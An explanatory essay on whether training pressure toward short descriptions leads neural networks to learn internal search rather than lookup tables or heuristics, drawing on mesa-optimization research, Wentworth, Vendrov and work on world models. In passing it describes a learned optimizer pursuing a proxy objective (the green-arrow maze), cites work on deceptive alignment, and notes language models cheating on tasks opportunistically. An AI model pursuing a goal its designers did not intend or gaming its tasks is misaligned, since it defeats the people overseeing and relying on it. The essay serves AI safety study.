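# Does pressure for short descriptions make trained systems learn search rather than lookup tables?

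## Policies, lookup tables, search and description length

A program that plays chess or steers a robot has to choose actions based on what it observes. One way is to use a lookup table, which stores an answer for every situation the program may meet. Another is to use search, a procedure for working out on the spot which action serves a stored goal. Machine-learning engineers seldom choose between the two by hand. Instead, they run a training process that adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs score well, so nobody designs the network's inner workings. AI safety researchers disagree about which of the two this training tends to produce. According to one influential argument, training that favors short solutions should favor search, because a procedure for finding answers is often far shorter to write down than the answers themselves. Evaluating this argument requires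 precise definitions of lookup tables, search and description length.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation or history of observations, regardless of how it arrives at that action. Altair (2024), in *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem*, uses the word this way for anything that may or may not turn out to plan.

### One maze, four policies

Suppose a maze on a 20 by 20 grid has no loops, so that a single direct route joins any two cells. Given the current cell and a target cell, the policy must step north, east, south or west until it reaches the target.

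The simplest solution is a *lookup table*, a policy that stores a separate entry for each input it can handle. An input here is a pair of cells, and there are 400 × 399 = 159,600 pairs. Each entry is one of four moves, which takes two bits, so the table takes 319,200 bits. At run time the machine only has to find the right row. Programmers also call this step a search, but it compares a key with stored keys rather than comparing actions with each other.

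Much of this table is repetition, because the same first step leads toward whole regions of the maze. Route-finding software shortens such tables with run-length encoding, which replaces a string of equal entries with one entry and the position where the string begins. *Energy-Efficient Path Planning with Multi-Location Object Pickup for Mobile Robots* (2025) gives a small example in which a row of eight entries shrinks to two runs, one for the targets reached through each of two neighboring places. The method works best when the cells are listed in the order of a depth-first walk, which finishes each branch before starting the next and so keeps the cells of a branch together. In a loop-free maze, a cell with *k* onward branches then needs at most *k* + 2 runs, one for each branch and up to two for all the cells reached by going back the way the walk came. The 400 cells together need at most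 1,197 runs. At eleven bits per run, plus some extra bits to mark where rows end, the table takes about 14,000 bits, less than a twentieth of its former size, and gives the same answers. It is still a lookup table by the criterion in Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), since one can still point to the place that holds the answer for any given input.

A *heuristic* is a stored rule that covers many inputs and picks an action without comparing candidates. The classic one for mazes is to keep a hand on the left wall, which means turning left where there is an opening, otherwise going straight on, otherwise right, otherwise back. Altair observes that this rule solves every maze that has no loops. It needs no map and fits in a line or two of code, but the route can be long. The maze has 399 passages and the walker may go through each twice, so reaching a target three steps away can take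 nearly 800 steps. A designer might add further rules, such as walking straight to the target once it is in view. Whether the resulting heuristics make a good policy depends on whether the task rewards speed or only reaching the target.

*Search* means generating candidate actions or plans, scoring them against an objective and returning a good one. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for finding shortest routes, starts at the current cell, repeatedly extends the shortest partial route found so far, and stops when that route ends at the target. The candidates are partial routes and the score is their length. The algorithm needs a map, with one bit for each of the 760 places where a wall might stand between neighboring cells. The map is a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts what follows from an action. Altair's working picture of an agent has the same three parts: a world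 model, a planning module and a representation of what the agent values. A program for Dijkstra's algorithm takes a few hundred characters, so the program and map together might come to 4,000 bits. The same program can solve a different maze, including one with loops, if it is given a map of that maze.

The search is about eighty times shorter than the full table, but only three or four times shorter than the compressed one. The wall-following rule is shorter than all three.

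These four policies lie on a range, and engineers mostly use methods from the middle of it. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares methods for finding the length of the quickest route between two points on Western Europe's road network, which has 18 million junctions.

| Method | What it stores | Space | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
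| Dijkstra's algorithm | the road map | 0.4 GiB | 2.2 seconds |
| Arc flags | the map, plus a note on each road segment of the regions it lies on a quickest route to | 0.6 GiB | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Hub labels | for each junction, its distances to selected hubs | 18.8 GiB | 0.56 microseconds |
| Full table | the distance between every pair of junctions | 1.2 million GiB | 0.06 microseconds |

Nobody built the full table, so its figures are calculated rather than measured. Arc flags combine search and lookup. The program still searches, but it uses stored notes to rule out some roads, and it examines about 2,600 junctions per query where Dijkstra's algorithm examines 9.3 million. Much simpler programs also combine the two. In the discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood describes a program that squares the last digit of a number by computing the digit with arithmetic and then reading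 its square from a table of ten entries. One commenter there remarks that "almost all real-world programs are a mix of algorithm and lookup". The question of whether a program searches or looks things up is therefore often about how much of each it does, and which method handles which part of the job.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

*Description length* is the number of bits it takes to write something down in a stated language. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates this with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third is also random but has about four times as many 0s as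 1s, and that imbalance alone allows a description of roughly 7,200 bits.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program runs:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where *U* is the programming language, *p* a program and |*p*| its length in bits. The definition extends to functions, and so to policies: the complexity of a policy's behavior is the length of the shortest program that computes it. It follows that the full maze table and a search that gives the same answers have the *same* Kolmogorov complexity, because they compute the same function. The table is just a long way of writing that function down. Low complexity is a property of what a system does, and a system may do something simple by bulky means.

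No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but its dependence on *U* matters more here. The invariance theorem limits that dependence by showing that an object's complexities in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant *c* that does not depend on the object. Any program in the first language becomes a program in the second when an interpreter is put in front of it, and the constant is the length of that interpreter.

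The constant hardly matters for long objects, but it can decide which of two short programs is shorter. Suppose the interpreter takes 5,000 bits. The 4,000-bit maze search then takes at most 9,000 bits in the new language, still far below the full table's 319,200. But the search could easily become shorter than a 2,000-bit set of heuristics, for instance if the new language had a built-in command for finding shortest paths. Grünwald gives the same warning about small data samples, where the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. A neural network's weights are also a description language, and an unusual one, so a program that is short in Python may not be short in weights.

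### Paying for the model and for its mistakes

Short policies often make mistakes, so a fair comparison has to charge for those too. The *two-part code* does this. It is the oldest form of the minimum description length principle, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. For data *D*, the best hypothesis *H* is the one that minimizes

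$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to describe the data to somebody who already has the hypothesis, which is in effect a list of corrections. If *H* gives the data the probability *P*, the second term is −log₂ *P*, so a correct prediction made with certainty adds no bits and a correct one made with probability 1/4 adds two. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to correct, while a curve through every point leaves no errors but has a very long formula. The curve with the smallest total is usually somewhere between these two.

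In the maze, let *D* be the correct first move for each of the 159,600 pairs of cells. The full table takes 319,200 bits and needs no corrections. Suppose that a 1,000-bit heuristic, "step in the compass direction of the target", is right for 80 percent of the pairs. Marking the pairs it gets wrong and supplying the correct moves takes about 1.04 bits per pair, or 166,000 bits in total. The heuristic with its corrections is much shorter than the raw table, but much longer than the compressed table, which takes 14,000 bits.

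The first term is the weak point. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so someone has to choose the code. No choice is obviously right for a network with millions of weights.

### What gradient descent measures

Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, calculates how the training error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many thousands of times and never measures the length of a program. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual training loss is only the second term of the two-part code. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, but the size of the weights is a different quantity from the length of the shortest equivalent program.

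Even adding an explicit penalty for description length to the training objective may not be enough to make training find a short solution. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s holds an odd or an even number of 1s. They first used a compiler to set the weights by hand. The resulting network had a description length of about 870 bits under their measure and answered every test correctly, including tests on strings unlike those in the training data. They then trained from random weights with the length penalty in the objective. This network also fitted the training data perfectly, but its description length was 2.8 million bits and it scored only 60 percent on the unfamiliar strings. Training failed to find the short solution even though that solution scored better on the objective. This is one small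 task and one way of measuring length, and Shaw and colleagues attribute the failure to the optimizer rather than the objective.

"Training favors simplicity" is thus an empirical claim. For it to be true, something in the architecture, the penalties or the path of training must push toward short solutions without measuring their length. Some evidence links short descriptions to successful training. Yang and colleagues estimated from the course of training how many bits of information a network's weights had absorbed. On two standard sets of images, this estimate correlated at above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. They also report that researchers still dispute whether Occam's razor applies to networks with more weights than they need. A correlation with good generalization also doesn't show whether the short solution is a search, a heuristic or something in between.

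### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the vocabulary for trained systems that search. It calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The *base optimizer* is the process that selects the learned system, such as gradient descent or natural selection. A *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta") is a learned system that is itself an optimizer. Its objective is not guaranteed to match the one the base optimizer uses to score it.

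The definition concerns structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. In *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, Powell groups neural networks with lookup tables as functions that map a situation to a decision without solving an optimization problem. That describes how engineers use networks, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network could still run a planning algorithm in its layers. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained that a searcher and a bundle of heuristics can produce identical results on every training example. Their behavior in training then doesn't distinguish them, and the biases of the training process determine which one is learned.

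Whether a system learns search or a lookup table matters because a system that searches may pursue its objective competently in situations that training never covered, even if its designers intended a different objective. In Hubinger's example, a network is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. When it is later placed in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, it navigates competently to the arrow and ignores the exit.

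## The argument that pressure for short descriptions favors search

The main reason to expect training to produce search is compression. Hubinger and colleagues make this argument in four steps. Performing well on some tasks requires a very complex policy. Base optimizers are generally biased toward learned algorithms of low complexity, so among policies that perform equally well, training should favor a highly compressed one. Search is compressed because the base optimizer only has to encode how to look for good actions, not the actions themselves. Finally, a system that can identify the important features of its environment at run time needs less prior information about them, which shortens its description further.

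In the first step, "complex" has to mean long when written out case by case, because any policy that a short search program computes has low Kolmogorov complexity. The argument therefore applies to tasks where the list of correct actions is long but a short program can produce it.

Board games fit this description well. Chess, Go and shogi have an enormous number of positions, but one strategy works in all of them, a tree search that looks ahead through possible moves and replies, guided by heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues contrast these games with a classifier trained on random noise. If each of 10,000 images is assigned at random to one of ten classes, the labels carry about 33,000 bits and almost certainly can't be described in many fewer, so a system that gets them all right has to store them.

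Tic-tac-toe is an exception for a different reason. A few simple heuristics are enough to play it perfectly, so search is unnecessary. Proving that a task's lookup table is too long therefore wouldn't show that the task requires search, because a short set of heuristics might be enough.

On AXRP, Hubinger extended the argument to language models, which learn to predict how a text continues. What a person would write next is very complex to describe exactly. He suggested that a search for the best continuation is a shorter description, since writers search for the right word. He thought language models were less likely to learn search than systems that learn to act in an environment over many steps, but still not unlikely to.

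### Where the pressure comes from

Gradient descent never measures the length of a program, so the second step needs a mechanism. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an online version of the same work, list three:

- **Explicit penalties.** Engineers can add *regularization*, a penalty or constraint that discourages complex solutions. They can also make many connections share one weight, or leave most connections out.
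- **Architecture.** Neural networks are more likely to fit a simple function to the training data even without regularization.
- **Limited size.** A network's size puts a hard limit on the complexity of the functions it can represent. A base optimizer that selects for performance will squeeze as much as it can into the available room, and this favors compressed policies.

Larger size can also favor search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the wider the range of algorithms a network can carry out, the more likely training is to find a search among them. A large network has room for a search but is under less pressure to compress than a small one, which may lack the room. The argument is therefore strongest for a network that is big enough to hold the search but too small to hold the alternatives.

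The bias toward simple functions supports only part of the argument. It counts against a table that holds only the training cases. Such a table gives no sensible answer for other inputs, and a description of what it computes has to list those cases. But to favor search over a set of heuristics that computes the same function, the bias would have to act on how the weights produce the answers.

Hubinger and colleagues hedge their conclusion. A tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer. A base optimizer that looked for the shortest source code might plausibly find a mesa-optimizer. They write that it is "less clear" how far selection favors mesa-optimizers under realistic training methods. On AXRP, Hubinger guessed that a bare-bones search would not be hard to encode in a plain network's weights, given enough layers to generate options and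 then refine them. He added that he had no strong results to show that search is simple in this sense.

### Many tasks, one budget

The same paper contains a second argument, which concerns variety rather than length. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. The base optimizer has a total of *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* different instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. It can tune the system's behavior directly, in which case it has to spread its effort over all *N* instances. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a learned algorithm that supplies *x* bits of optimization by itself in whichever instance it meets. Each instance then receives

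$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the base optimizer chooses the *x* that makes this sum largest.

Suppose that each bit of run-time optimization takes 100 bits to build. With 10 instances, spending those 100 bits on direct tuning would give each instance 10 bits, so tuning is better. With 1,000 instances, tuning would give each only a tenth of a bit, so building the search is ten times better. In general, extending the search is worthwhile as long as the next bit of run-time optimization takes fewer than *N* bits to build, where *N* is the number of instances.

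The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy matters a great deal for the choice between search and heuristics, because it means that no rule that helps in one instance can help in another. Heuristics are useful because they cover many cases, so this assumption excludes them, and the model instead compares search with something close to a lookup table.

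### Wentworth's stronger version

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, draws a firmer conclusion from compression, and he compares search with a more plausible alternative than a lookup table. In this alternative, a trained system consists of many separate computations, each of which switches on in certain situations and pushes toward things that coincided with reward in the past. For example, a robot rewarded for making people smile might have one routine for telling jokes, another for cooking and a third for tidying up. Wentworth thinks we can probably rule this out, because such a collection is much less compact than an explicit search with one or a few simple objectives.

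His mechanism depends on how many settings of the parameters produce a given solution. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary without changing the behavior. It therefore takes up more of the space of possible settings, and training is more likely to find it.

A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a solution works only if each of its *k* parameters falls within a particular sixteenth of its range. A random setting meets that condition with probability 2<sup>−4*k*</sup>. If a search needs 1,000 parameters and a collection of routines needs 1,100, the search takes up 2<sup>400</sup> times as much of the parameter space. If training picked settings roughly in proportion to the space they take up, even a modest saving in parameters would determine which solution it found. But the calculation assumes that the search needs fewer parameters,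 and Wentworth offers no measurement of that.

Wentworth also uses "search" more broadly than the previous section did, to mean any general routine that can take a goal and find a way to reach it. The routine might split a problem into subproblems, generate new heuristics, reuse stored solutions or apply rules of thumb specific to its environment. It might spend little of its time listing actions and scoring them. He expects a trained system to have one such routine, or at most a few. This broader claim is easier to defend, partly because many of the stored heuristics that critics contrast with search count as part of search under his definition.

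Compression can also apply to a system's objectives. A short routine that derives a suitable goal from the current situation may take fewer bits than a list of goals, so a preference for compact systems doesn't by itself imply a single fixed objective.

### Counting the bits

Neither version of the argument adds up the parts of a searching policy. Hubinger later provided most of the list. Posting as evhub (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective, and measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. He doesn't expect real networks to divide so neatly. With a fourth term for stored heuristics, the length of a searching policy is

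$$L_{\text{search}} = L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{objective}} + L_{\text{world model}} + L_{\text{heuristics}}$$

while a table with *N* entries of *b* bits each has length

$$L_{\text{table}} = N \times b$$

Search code can be very short. nanochess' *Toledo Atomchess Game* describes a chess program whose first version took 481 bytes, or 3,848 bits. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, that version searches three plies (single moves by one player) deep. The programmer, Óscar Toledo Gutiérrez, later cut it to 326 bytes. A version that adds castling, en passant and promotion to a queen takes 779 bytes, or 6,232 bits. These figures include the search, the scoring and the rules of the game, which serve as the world model. The earlier allowance of 4,000 bits for a maze search is therefore realistic, at least in ordinary machine code.

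Stored heuristics can take far more room than a search algorithm. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined a hand-written tree search with heuristics learned by a neural network. Such a network has millions of weights, so the heuristics made up nearly all of the program's length.

A long objective can also cancel out the reduction in description length that search provides. Hubinger and colleagues mention a trivial objective that any system maximizes, which scores actions 1 if they are the ones the system in fact takes and 0 otherwise. A search with this objective could reproduce any lookup table, but it would have to compare each action it scores with the table's entry, so the objective would be as long as the table. Search therefore gives a shorter description only where a short objective picks out the right actions.

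### A single maze

Hubinger and colleagues argue that strong enough pressure for short descriptions could favor search even when the training environment doesn't vary. In their example, the learned algorithm receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish, and training uses the same maze every time. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of the correct turns is long, while a general path-finding program is fairly short. A training process that selects for short programs might then find one that solves all mazes, even though training used only one maze.

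Recording which way to go at a junction with two ways onward takes one bit, so a stored route with *n* such junctions takes about *n* bits, plus a little code for following the corridors between them. If the path-finder takes 4,000 bits, it becomes shorter than the stored route once the route has more than about 4,000 junctions.

In a maze without loops, every junction on the route has its own side branch, so a route with 4,000 junctions requires a maze of at least 8,000 cells, or a grid of about 90 by 90. In the 20 by 20 maze of the previous section, a route can have at most 200 junctions. Memorizing one route through that maze takes about 200 bits, a twentieth of the length of the path-finder.

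Variety changes the comparison much faster than size does:

| Training mazes | Junctions per route | Bits for stored routes | Bits for path-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 4,000 |

Storing routes also takes some extra bits to tell the mazes apart, which slightly increases the path-finder's advantage. With a thousand mazes, a system that memorizes routes is at least fifty times longer than one that searches, though the wall-following rule would still be shorter than either. For a system that trains on one small task, the generality of search adds length without any benefit.

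### When the world model has to be stored

The path-finder in this example receives the maze as input, so the only part of its world model it has to store is the rule that one can step between neighboring cells with no wall between them. In many tasks, the input doesn't include the map. A route planner that receives only a position and a destination has to store the map. The road map of Western Europe in the comparison by Bast and colleagues takes about 3.4 billion bits, which is nearly a million times the length of a path-finding program. A planner that stores this map is still far shorter than the full table of distances, but search code makes up almost none of its length.

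Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about description length with an example about human motives. To aim directly at spreading their genes, people would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of how their actions affect their genetic success. Early humans could not see or feel anything that revealed the existence of DNA, so they could not have learned any part of that model from their environment. Models of food and pain can be much shorter because they relate directly to what people sense.

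*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. A stored model still has to include whatever matters for choosing actions, which may be a lot in a complicated environment.

A large world model weakens the case for search only if other kinds of policy don't need one. evhub assumes that all the models he compares need essentially the same world model, but those models are all optimizers with different objectives. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that applies to any competent policy, whatever its inner workings.

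Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what follows each action. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals, which it must reach in order, and some goals offer a choice between two or more such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

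$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer does this by offering the agent bets. The agent has to return to the state and take the action many times. Its first move commits it to one of two goals: that the outcome in question follows at most *k* times, or that it follows more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the more likely one. The observer repeats the offer with increasing values of *k* until the agent's choice switches. The switch comes near the typical number of occurrences, so dividing the value of *k* at the switch by the number of tries gives an estimate of *P*. If *P* is 1/2, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error is at most 0.075.

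Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they observe only in part. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

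The theorem has a consequence for description length. The observer's procedure is a fixed program that works for every agent of this kind. Anyone who has a description of the policy can run the procedure on it and obtain the world model, so

$$K(\text{world model}) \le K(\text{policy}) + c$$

where *c* is the length of the procedure. A policy with this much competence can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the model that the procedure extracts, whether it searches, follows heuristics or looks up its answers. The world model therefore adds to the length of every candidate and largely drops out of the comparison. What remains on one side is the search code, the objective and any heuristics that guide the search. On the other side are the rules by which a policy without search turns the same knowledge into actions.

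Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also show that the theorem doesn't apply to agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action, by constructing one whose optimal choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Agents with very few goals may also be exempt, because they may need to model only a small part of their environment. The description length added by a large world model therefore counts against search on narrow tasks, but much less on broad ones.

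Even where the model's length cancels out of the comparison, its size can make the remaining difference hard to detect. If every candidate carries billions of bits of knowledge, a saving of a few thousand bits is about a millionth of the total. An exact preference for shorter programs would still favor the shorter candidate, but a rough one might not. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, even an explicit length penalty failed to produce a far larger saving.

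### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument from short descriptions to search depends on eight premises:

1. The correct actions take many bits to list case by case, but a short program can compute them.
2. Training favors short mechanisms inside the network, in addition to simple relations between input and output.
3. A search that is short in program code is also short in a network's weights.
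4. The pressure toward short solutions remains strong in networks with a very large number of parameters.
5. Search is shorter than the best available set of heuristics, as well as shorter than a table.
6. The objective is short, and policies that don't search need much the same world model as those that do.
7. The extra running time of search doesn't outweigh the saving in length.
8. Gradient descent can reach a search through small changes that mostly improve performance along the way. Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any benefit.

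## The argument that gradient descent favors heuristics over search

Ivan Vendrov (2022) makes the main opposing argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. He argues that search uses computing resources that a better direct policy could have used, and that the pressure toward short descriptions is too weak to make up for this. Vendrov at first agreed with Wentworth that compression favors search, provided training covers a very large number of tasks, but he later came to doubt that gradient descent prefers short programs at all.

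### A fixed budget

As Vendrov describes it, a programmer looks for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly. Short programs are easier to write and analyze, and in most jobs the programmer's time is worth far more than the computer's. When running time doesn't matter, the shortest program is usually a search with a simple objective. An extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order.

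The designers of a neural network choose its size in advance, so every setting of the weights takes about the same time to run. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent adjusts the weights toward the best approximate answer within those limits. Unlike a penalty on running time, a fixed budget gives no reward for finishing early, so a policy loses nothing by using all of it.

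Suppose such a network has 50 steps and 5 billion operations to choose a chess move. If it compares 1,000 possible positions, each one gets 5 million operations and 100 bytes of memory, about three times what it takes to store the position. Looking ahead also uses up steps, because the network has to work out a move before it can judge the reply. Looking three moves ahead leaves about 16 steps for each move. A policy that goes straight from the position to a move can use all the steps and operations on the current position. Vendrov thinks that training under such limits might well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

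Which policy plays better depends on how much the extra operations improve a direct judgment, and Vendrov offers no measurements of that. He writes that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent selects in realistic environments. He also allows an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as solving randomly generated mazes. Heuristics help little there, so using operations for search wastes few of them, and even a slight preference for simplicity could be enough to favor search. The budget argument is therefore strongest where the same patterns keep recurring.

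Vendrov's claim is only about search, which he defines as evaluating a number of candidates and then returning the best one. The more candidates a process considers, the more "search-like" he calls it. His standard example of something that doesn't search is a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference. It has a goal and a representation of the outcome, but it doesn't evaluate alternative actions. Vendrov thinks gradient descent might well select for this kind of control, including systems in which high-level controllers set the targets of lower ones. A network could then pursue a goal without being a mesa-optimizer.

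He suspects that this would make it safer. At a given level of capability, search seems to him more brittle than control and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations, although he accepts that either could be lethal in a capable enough system. From this he speculates, contrary to a common view in AI safety, that an agent trained from start to finish by gradient descent may be safer than a tool that writes computer programs on request, because the tool, like human programmers, would tend to write programs that search with a simple objective.

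### How training gets there

The order of learning may also favor heuristics, because a heuristic can help as soon as it appears, while a half-built search may not. In the exchange with Wentworth, one participant suggested, with low confidence, that early heuristics might leave too little training signal for search to develop later. If heuristics already choose well in 95 percent of cases, only the other 5 percent still train the network to choose better.

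A related suggestion is that gradient descent may favor narrower improvements than evolution does, though this contrast is probably weaker than it first appears. Mutations are random, and natural selection acts on their effect over a whole life, so a general-purpose mechanism can spread because it is useful in many situations. Gradient descent instead computes which small change to each weight would help on each training example. But it then averages these changes over many examples, which also favors a change that helps a little in all of them.

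### Short policies that don't search

Even strong pressure for short descriptions need not lead to search, as the wall-following rule shows. Altair uses this rule in looking for conditions under which good performance would guarantee that a policy has the internal structure of an agent. He proposes considering only policies that perform well across a class of environments and have descriptions no longer than an agent's. The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables, which need a row for every possible history of observations.

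The length limit does not exclude the wall-follower, which gets a perfect score if the mazes have no loops and the policy is scored only on whether it eventually reaches the end. The wall-follower is also far shorter than the path-finder and its map, so a tighter limit would exclude the path-finder first.

Longer runs help the wall-follower in this class of mazes, although Altair expects them to favor agents over heuristics. The wall-follower needs fewer than 800 steps to reach any cell of the 20 by 20 maze, so its slowness would show with a limit of 100 steps but not with a limit of 800. A shorter deadline or a more varied set of environments defeats the wall-follower, which is why Altair wants the class to be diverse. In a maze with loops, for example, it can circle the target forever. Whether a short description points to search therefore depends on the tasks and on how the designers score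 them.

### Goals that depend on the situation

According to one reply to Wentworth, something very like his collection of situation-dependent routines can also be compact. A system could store a goal generator that would take the current situation and the system's beliefs and return a mix of goals like those that earned reward in similar situations during training.

Another participant thought this merely moved the goal up a level, because somebody who wants to win will aim for checkmate in chess and for scoring in football, but the real goal in both is winning. The reply was that a process that produces goals is not itself a goal, just as a search is not a plan.

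The reply is closer to Wentworth's position than it may seem, because some procedure still has to find actions that serve the generated goals, and the reply's author agreed that this involves search of some sort. The reply weakens the case for a mesa-optimizer with one fixed objective but leaves the case for search largely unchanged.

### Language models as collections of shallow circuits

A proposal from March 2026 applies the case for heuristics to large language models. Its author would have expected in 2019 that systems as capable as the models of early 2026 would be relentless optimizers, and was struck that these models mostly did not behave that way. To explain this, the author proposes that a language model resembles a lookup table whose entries are *circuits*, small pieces of computation that each do one limited job. One circuit's outputs can be another's inputs. The network can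 hold very many circuits because it stores them in *superposition*, meaning that they share neurons and tolerate some interference from each other. The author guesses, extremely speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

One reason to expect heuristics rather than search is that a network takes few steps in sequence compared with how much it does at once. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, represents each piece of text as a list of 12,288 numbers. Adding up that many numbers takes 13 or 14 rounds if pairs are added in parallel. Each layer needs several such sums in a row, so one pass through the model's 96 layers takes several thousand rounds. The same pass uses 175 billion weights. The model therefore has much more room for many short computations in parallel than for a single long one.

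The author's other reason is that models often try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failed attempt to work out a better one. When they cheat on a task, they seem to do so opportunistically rather than as part of a larger plan. But trying a strategy, checking the result and moving on if it fails is a crude form of search. The model carries it out in the text it writes, over many forward passes, even if no single pass contains a search.

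The author admitted not having worked out how such chains of written reasoning fit the theory, and critics focused on this gap. Each new *token*, a word or piece of a word, requires another pass through the network, so a long chain involves far more sequential steps than a single pass. The author regarded the token as a bottleneck because it carries only about ten bits from one pass to the next. Critics replied that later passes can also use the internal results of earlier ones through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of a text. A result computed in an early layer at one token is available to higher layers at every later token. This channel is also limited, because information can only move up through about a hundred layers before it has to go through the text.

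Several critics also pointed out that people have a small short-term memory and rely mostly on shallow habits, yet can plan by stringing thoughts together. In principle, shallow circuits can be combined into any program, just as simple logic gates can be combined into a computer. The shallowness of the parts is therefore weak evidence about whether the whole system searches.

The proposal's conclusions about safety drew the sharpest criticism. The author suggested that if every circuit is small, safety training might check nearly all of them and weaken or delete the bad ones. One critic could not see what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact to be "aligned", and thought the author drew broad conclusions from a vague model. The evidence is thin, consisting of an estimate of depth and some impressions of behavior, with no count of circuits in any real model.

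### A prediction about rare tasks

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) proposes a theory that is easier to test. Under this theory, a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. This is a looser sense of "lookup table", since it doesn't require an exact match. The theory covers which tasks models can do, but not how they do them.

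Cunningham classifies tasks by how difficult they are and how rare they are in human life. He predicts that rarity will be a relatively better guide to a language model's success than to a person's. For example, a typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules, but a typical language model should be far better at chess, because so much of the model's skill comes from imitation.

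Rare tasks that split into common ones are an exception. Few texts contain a request for both the product of 132 and 832 and the capital of Bolivia, but a model that can separate the two requests has seen many like each of them. Cunningham uses the same idea to explain why models fail more often at software tasks that take people longer. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a rare one. He marks this passage of his draft as needing correction, and he gives no results for chmess.

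Testing a chess program on an altered game such as chmess would help show whether it searches or relies on heuristics. A program that searches can look ahead as well in chmess as in chess if it is given the new rules, although any heuristics it learned from chess may mislead it. A program that relies entirely on those heuristics should play much worse. Poor results on chmess would therefore be evidence against a search that works for any game, but the program could still be using a search that depends heavily on learned judgments of positions. The exception for tasks that split into familiar steps also needs limits, because almost any task does so if the steps are small enough. The theory predicts little unless someone decides in advance which steps count as familiar.

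*Against LLM Reductionism* warns against inferring too much from the claim that language models are "just" massive lookup tables. The label suggests that they only memorize, but there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world similar to people's.

### What the two sides mean by search

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2022) replies to Vendrov. Wentworth uses "search" broadly, for anything that can turn a wide range of goals into plans. He argues that many people wrongly picture a system that proposes whole plans more or less at random and throws out the bad ones, which he agrees is hopelessly inefficient for large problems.

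His example is planning a trip to the grocery store. Free time is scarce and stores are plentiful, so a busy person first looks for a gap in the calendar. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so the person picks a gap at the end of the day, and then any store on the way home will do. Each step rules out a huge number of plans, so the person never has to list them and rate each one.

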